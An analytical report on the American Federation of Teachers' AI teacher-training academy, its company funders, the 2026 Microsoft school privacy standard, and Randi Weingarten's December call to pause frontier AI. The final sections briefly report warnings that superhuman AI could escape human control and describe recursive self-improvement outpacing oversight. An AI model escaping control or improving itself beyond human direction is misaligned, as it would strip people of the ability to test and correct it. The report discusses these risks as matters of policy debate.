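The academy aims to train 400,000 educators by 2030, about one in ten American teachers. No public total appears to exist for how many it had trained by late 2026. K-12 Dive still reported only the target that September, and the available figures are for single events.

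The target requires training an average of 80,000 teachers a year, which would take 1,600 workshops of 50 people annually. The budget is less than $58 per teacher, some of it in computing access and engineers' time. Most of the 400,000 would therefore have to learn online or from colleagues who had attended a workshop, and a large reported total could include many people who had only taken a short course. Outsiders can't tell whether the academy is on schedule without a count of teachers trained and a definition of training.

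### The case for taking the companies' money

Weingarten told Gecker, "There is no one else who is helping us with this." In a launch-day email to members, she wrote that "no one is going to help us but us," citing the Trump administration's hostility to public education and an attempt to block AI regulation for a decade.

Some teachers were getting help elsewhere. By the fall of 2024, 48 percent of school districts had trained teachers on AI, up from 23 percent a year earlier, according to the research firm RAND, as cited in Alyson Klein's *Microsoft, OpenAI Partner With AFT to Train Teachers on AI* (2025). The training may not have been very thorough. In a Gallup and Walton Family Foundation survey released in May 2026, nearly 70 percent of teachers said they had received no guidance on using AI for tutoring or one-on-one instruction.

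Weingarten had a stronger argument about funders. The federal government was urging technology companies to pay for AI education, so the obvious alternatives to these three companies were others like them. The National Education Association also turned to Microsoft, but for a much smaller grant of $325,000 to help train at least 10,000 members in a school year. The AFT could also have used its own money. Spread over five years, $23 million is roughly $2.50 a year for each member. The union could probably have afforded a smaller academy without company funding, but it would have reached fewer teachers.

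Weingarten also argued that teachers needed a say in the tools. In its *National Academy for AI Instruction FAQs* (2025), the AFT called the partnership a matter of "strategic necessity, not blind trust" and warned that without it others would make the decisions. On privacy, for example, Weingarten told Sparks (2025), in *AFT's Randi Weingarten on Kids' Screen Time, AI, and Engaging Conservatives*, that individual teachers "don't have the power to control this" and that agreements with the companies were needed without federal rules. A union that represents 1.8 million people can ask for product changes that no single teacher could get. But it can ask without taking a company's money, and taking the money may make the union more reluctant to leave the partnership.

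### Objections from members and outside critics

On September 17, 2025, Kyle DeAngelis, who represents UFT members at a New York school, handed Weingarten a letter at the union's headquarters. He had written *An Open Letter to AFT President Randi Weingarten* (2025) with Lauren Monaco, who holds the same post at another school. They complained that the academy had begun "with little input from rank-and-file members like us". They wanted it to teach about racial bias in AI, the low-paid workers who help train chatbots, and the energy and water that data centers use, so that it would not become "a rubber stamp for tech companies", but they did not ask her to close it.

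The union maintained that members were shaping the curriculum and testing the tools, but this could be true of the members it chose to involve even if most others were left out. On the decision to create the academy, the dates support DeAngelis and Monaco, since even the executive council voted only after the launch. The content they requested overlaps with the guardrails, which cover fairness and the environment, but none of the nine principles covers the workers who train AI systems.

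Other critics were more concerned with what the companies gain. Kathleen Day, a lecturer at Johns Hopkins University's business school, asked "Who's training who?" in Chalkbeat's *National AI training hub for educators to open* (2025). She argued that teachers give AI's makers "a wealth of information" when they explain how they would use the technology. Smith had presented this as a benefit at the launch, saying that teachers would be able to tell technology companies how to make AI that serves children better. Both descriptions are accurate, because teachers can't influence a product without telling its maker what they need. The issue is what the union gets in exchange, which in 2025 was money and promises on privacy. The promises were hard to check because, according to the critical timeline, the contracts were not public.

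In *An Uncomfortable Union*, Cherkin and Champney (2026) called the partnership "a strategic error" and compared it to a tobacco company paying for courses on nicotine addiction. The comparison is too harsh, because teachers find real uses for AI. A San Antonio teacher of English learners could have a chatbot translate a difficult passage into Pashto or rewrite it at a student's reading level. But a funder can benefit from a course it did not write, because teachers who learn to plan lessons with chatbots are likely to use them more.

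Truthdig's *Randi Weingarten’s AI Betrayal* makes the related complaint that the companies want students to see AI as inevitable. The trainer in San Antonio did tell teachers that AI, "like it or not, is part of our world". But Weingarten had said much the same to her executive council in June 2023, two years before the companies funded the academy, so their money is unlikely to be the source of the idea.

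Cherkin and Champney also cited the AFT's break with the Gates Foundation as a precedent. The union took almost $11 million from the foundation between 2009 and 2014, and Weingarten ended the arrangement after members came to distrust the foundation's influence on education. Cherkin and Champney wanted members to force the same break with the AI companies.

Weingarten defended the companies in May 2026, saying they had "kept their promises" not to influence the training, according to Sparks (2026), in *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans*. She and Holleran both had an interest in saying so, but there is no good evidence that the companies wrote or vetoed any course. She was less satisfied with their response to the academy's standards for safety, privacy and data security, which the companies had been slower to accept because they would have to change their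 products. The AFT (2026) announced that Microsoft had agreed to a school standard that September and that Anthropic had signed a binding agreement in November.

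## Limits on AI in schools and a call for a pause, 2026

In April 2026 Weingarten joined Senator Bernie Sanders and several labor leaders on Capitol Hill to warn against leaving decisions about AI to technology companies. According to the AFT, she called AI the most fundamental change of her lifetime, "and maybe in all of history". Her detailed proposals that spring were still mostly about schools and jobs.

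### The May speech

Weingarten presented a ten-point plan at the National Press Club in Washington on May 27, in the speech *Devices down, eyes up, hands-on* (2026). Its main limits were:

- No screens, including online tests, from prekindergarten through second grade, unless there is a compelling reason, such as a child's special needs.
- No student-facing AI (tools that pupils use directly) in elementary school, and only supervised use after that.
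- No companion chatbots, which simulate human relationships, until at least age 16.

Her evidence was mainly about screens. She cited the neuroscientist Jared Cooney Horvath, who found that fourth and eighth graders' scores on a national test had risen for years, then began to fall, often sharply, after states expanded classroom technology. She acknowledged that correlation is not causation. The cause is hard to isolate because children got smartphones in the same years as school laptops. The case for keeping AI out of elementary schools is more precautionary. Weingarten worried about "cognitive offloading", in which a pupil takes an answer from a chatbot instead of working through a problem.

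She also wanted an independent research consortium to study how AI and screens affect students, without money from the industries whose products it examined. This funding rule is stricter than the one the AFT applies to its own teacher-training academy, which AI companies fund.

Weingarten suggested a "tech tax" on large technology companies to help pay for the disruption AI causes, such as lost jobs. It could apply to earnings, some business operations, hardware or data processing, but she gave no rate. Sparks noted that it was unclear whether only AI developers would pay.

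The other points included more school funding, more project-based learning and a "gold standard" for AI safety and privacy in schools. Weingarten said she was not calling for "an AI ban or a Chromebook bonfire".

### What the July convention adopted

Delegates made most of the plan union policy in July by adopting the resolution *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, listed in AFT's *Resolutions adopted at Convention 2026* (2026). The text submitted to delegates, printed in AFT's *2026 Committee Reports* (2026), contains the limits for pupils, the research consortium and the tax. It also commits the union to seek binding limits on data centers' emissions and water use, and to oppose the unrestricted use of AI in warfare.

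The terms on labor contracts are more detailed than those of 2024. The AFT would seek a legally enforceable right for unions to negotiate over how employers choose, buy, introduce and monitor AI. Employers could not use AI that affects hiring, evaluation, discipline, workload, pay or dismissal without protections negotiated with the union. As in 2024, the union has to win these rights from legislatures or one contract at a time. Weingarten had predicted in May that AI would come up in "virtually every contract negotiation" that year. The AFT's local in St. Paul, Minnesota, had already put language on AI into its new contract, according to Sparks.

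The resolution also supports strong state and federal regulation of AI. In a May post, *The Race Around AI*, Weingarten criticized the Trump administration for trying to restrict what states could do. Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI* reported in September that President Trump had joined the industry's push to block state regulation. Supporters of a single national rule argue that companies can't easily follow fifty different sets of laws. Their argument is reasonable if a federal law replaces the state laws, but much weaker if the state laws are overridden while Congress has passed nothing comparable.

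### How the Microsoft standard becomes binding

At the start of September, the New York City and Los Angeles school systems announced moratoriums on student-facing AI. Weingarten supported both, according to K-12 Dive. New York's lasts a year and covers most high schools as well as the lower grades, so it goes well beyond her own proposal. The AFT said both cities had adopted a framework similar to hers, though Los Angeles had begun restricting screens the month before her speech.

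On September 9 Weingarten, Michael Mulgrew of the UFT and Brad Smith of Microsoft announced the National AI Safety and Privacy Standard. The standard restricts what Microsoft can do with school data and gives schools more control over the company's AI products, but it does not ban AI from classrooms.

The legal parties are Microsoft and the academy, for which Weingarten signed on September 7. Their contract is the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026). A school district gets enforceable rights of its own in three steps:

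1. Microsoft makes the protections available to every US school district, starting on November 1.
2. A district asks for them, and Microsoft adds them to the district's license, data privacy agreement or an addendum. The wording can vary, but the protections must be at least as strong.
3. The district can then enforce them under its own contract. If Microsoft commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, the district can end the contract and seek damages.

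At the announcement, Smith said the protections would take effect for every district on November 1 whether or not it acted, according to Gioino (2026) in *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate*. But the signed text covers customers who have opted in, and under Microsoft's fact sheet, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, districts add the protections to their agreements. Microsoft may well handle every school's data the same way, but a district that hasn't added the terms probably can't sue over them.

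The ten protections have exceptions, some of them important:

| Protection | What Microsoft must do | Main exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| No training on school data | Keep student and staff data out of AI training, even with names removed | Safety and security work, such as detecting self-harm risk or grooming |
| Data minimization | Collect only what a product needs, with no keystroke logging, long-term profiling or biometrics | A district can approve exceptions in writing; two public-speaking tools are exempt |
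| Customer ownership | Never sell the data or use it for advertising; let districts export and delete it | Deletion can take 180 days, or longer for legal or safety reasons |
| Human oversight | Allow human review of AI decisions; offer no companion chatbots | Districts can switch on features that act on a student's behalf |
| Accountability | Hold outside certifications; report data breaches within 72 hours | Microsoft lacks one certification, on managing AI, and aims to get it by the end of 2027 |
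| Security | Encrypt data, restrict access and pay for yearly independent testing | The academy sees test results under confidentiality terms |
| Transparency for families | Publish plain-language guides to its AI products | Families and districts can't enforce this duty |
| Equity and accessibility | Build accessible products and fund an independent study of how they serve different students | Only the academy can enforce the duty to fund the study |
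| No feature creep or lock-in | Give notice of major new features, let districts control them and let customers leave with their data | Existing contracts determine how Microsoft gives notice |
| Long-term responsibility | Keep the bans on training and sale permanently | Two clauses conflict on whether the duty to report breaches can end after two years |

Weingarten overstated the strength of the agreement with Microsoft when she called it "iron-clad". The academy has weaker remedies than a district with its own contract. It can go to court, but its main sanction is to remove Microsoft from the standard and announce the removal. It must first give the company time to fix the problem, and it cannot remove Microsoft merely because the company is still working diligently on a fix. The agreement runs for two years, and Microsoft can leave on 60 days' notice.

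### Objections to the standard

Some of the sharpest criticism came from the left, in the World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026). It objected that Microsoft funds the academy that negotiated the deal, that union members never voted on the deal, and that the standard leaves out the products schools use every day. In July, delegates had endorsed seeking such a standard, but they did not vote on this text.

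The standard covers generative AI products designed and marketed primarily for education, and excludes general-purpose software for office work, communication, search and cloud computing. The World Socialist Web Site took this to exclude Microsoft 365, Teams, Azure and the AI assistant Copilot. The standard does not name these products, and a version of Copilot built for schools might qualify. Still, the concern is serious, and a district would be wise to get a written list of covered products.

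The website also argued that the bans on using AI to grade, discipline or monitor students restrict teachers, not Microsoft. This is true of grading and discipline, where the academy promises only to teach educators not to let AI decide alone. But the claim is wrong about monitoring, because the data rules forbid Microsoft itself from tracking behavior or inferring emotions.

Another gap is telemetry, the technical data about how people use a product. Once Microsoft has removed identifying details, it can use this data to improve products, though not to train generative models. In *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, Sparks (2026) cited research showing that AI models can often identify people in anonymized data by combining small clues. Her example used a student's essay and a teacher's letter, which the standard protects as school data. Usage data alone probably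 carries less risk, but removing names does not eliminate it.

Josh Golin, the executive director of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, applauded the unions but said they "should never have been in this position". He argued that the agreement unfairly makes schools enforce a contract when regulators should be enforcing a law. A small district has few lawyers and little chance of discovering what happens to its data inside Microsoft. Golin also feared that policymakers would see the deal as a reason not to legislate. He thought it did not address the more basic question of whether pupils should use AI at school. Fairplay wants schools to pause generative AI for five years.

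Weingarten answered that "no one else, including the federal government, has stepped up". She told Gioino that she wanted safeguards in law and called the agreement "a very important first step". Her answer justifies acting before Congress does, but it leaves the burden on schools, whereas a law could protect pupils even in districts that never ask Microsoft for anything.

In September Weingarten said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both said they were willing to make a similar agreement. Anthropic had promised that summer to align its Claude for Teachers program with the union's standards. In August the company clarified that teachers who uploaded student work without their district's approval might still break federal privacy law, Sparks reported. On November 9 the AFT announced a legally binding agreement with Anthropic. OpenAI does not appear to have signed one by early December.

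### From classrooms to finance and catastrophic risk

The convention had also voted to align members' pension investments with the union's goals. Weingarten said the resolution would help pension trustees manage the risk of an AI bubble, according to Sparks. On September 15 she wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who chairs the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of federal financial regulators. She urged an immediate investigation of the AI industry's "debt-laden expansion", which the AFT (2026) called an existential threat to members' retirement security.

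In January, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter to Bessent that gives more of the reasoning. Technology companies used to pay for AI mostly out of profits or by selling shares, but they were increasingly borrowing through complex and opaque debt markets. Their planned spending also seemed to exceed any realistic near-term demand. If the revenue falls short, pension funds could lose money as lenders and shareholders. Most public school teachers have pensions that promise a fixed benefit, so the first losses would probably fall on state and local budgets, which also pay for schools. "Existential" therefore seems too strong for most members' pensions, but the request for an investigation was reasonable.

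The same day, Weingarten appeared on a panel at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. According to the World Socialist Web Site, the other speakers included Sanders, Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO and Steve Bannon, a former strategist for President Trump. The site condemned her for sharing a platform with Bannon. The guest list suggests that alarm about AI now crosses party lines, which could matter to a union seeking legislation.

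On the day of the Microsoft announcement, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that superhuman AI systems could escape control and destroy humanity. In her September 20 column, *AI safety must be the priority* (AFT, 2026), Weingarten urged officials to make safety as important as innovation. She wrote that warnings of rogue AI wiping out humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction", as quoted in VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*.

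### The call for a pause

On December 1, Weingarten first proposed a measure aimed at catastrophic risk, in the newsletter post *We Must Keep Humans in Control* (2026). She called for an immediate pause on developing and deploying "frontier AI systems that pose potentially catastrophic or existential risks". Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time. The pause would end once "meaningful, enforceable and independently verified safeguards" were in place.

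The call covers only frontier AI systems that are dangerous enough to pause, but Weingarten didn't say how to decide which systems qualify or who would decide. The pause could stop anything from a few unreleased models to the next major model from every leading developer. It is also unclear when the pause would end, since developers and their critics would disagree about which safeguards are meaningful.

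Weingarten also called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own capabilities without human direction. The worry is that each improved system could be better at making the next, until capabilities grow faster than people can test or control them. Unlike the pause, the proposed ban has no end condition. It applies to systems that modify themselves "independently", so engineers could presumably still use AI to help build new models. That limit would be hard to enforce, because a company can give AI more and more of the work while a person still formally approves each step.

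The call for a pause is Weingarten's own position as AFT president, written in the first person ("I am calling"). Delegates have not adopted it. The July resolution does not include a pause, and the next regular convention is in 2028. The executive council could endorse the call before then but does not appear to have done so.

Weingarten mainly argued that commercial competition is pushing AI ahead of anyone's ability to understand or govern it, and that voluntary promises from companies aren't enough. She rejected competition between nations as an excuse for inaction, but did not explain how to bind developers abroad. International competition is the hardest objection to a pause, because a country that stops alone may fall behind.

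A pause would also be hard to enforce at home. It would need action from the federal government, which Weingarten accused of an "extraordinary abdication of responsibility". In September she had worked around the government's inaction by negotiating with Microsoft, which wants schools as customers, but schools have far less influence over what a company builds in its laboratories.

### The funders and the pause

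Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, which fund the academy, all develop advanced AI, so Weingarten was asking for a halt to part of their business. She anticipated the objection and wrote that the pause was not a call to "walk away from the technology companies" that accept real, binding safeguards.

This works as a defense of the union's cooperation with Microsoft and Anthropic in schools, since both have signed binding agreements. But the Microsoft agreement covers school data and classroom products. It does not limit how powerful a model the company can build or require tests for catastrophic risks, so a company could meet every term and still develop the kind of system Weingarten wants to pause. OpenAI's role as one of the academy's two main funders is harder to defend by her own test, because it apparently has not signed even the school standard.

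The call is some evidence, though not very strong, against the fear that the companies' money would keep the union quiet, because the demand has had no consequences for the companies so far. Weingarten did not make the partnership depend on whether they stop developing dangerous systems, and none of the three appears to have responded publicly in the first days after her post. The union would put more pressure on them if it set a deadline for OpenAI to sign the school standard, or refused further money from any company that rejected safeguards on frontier development.
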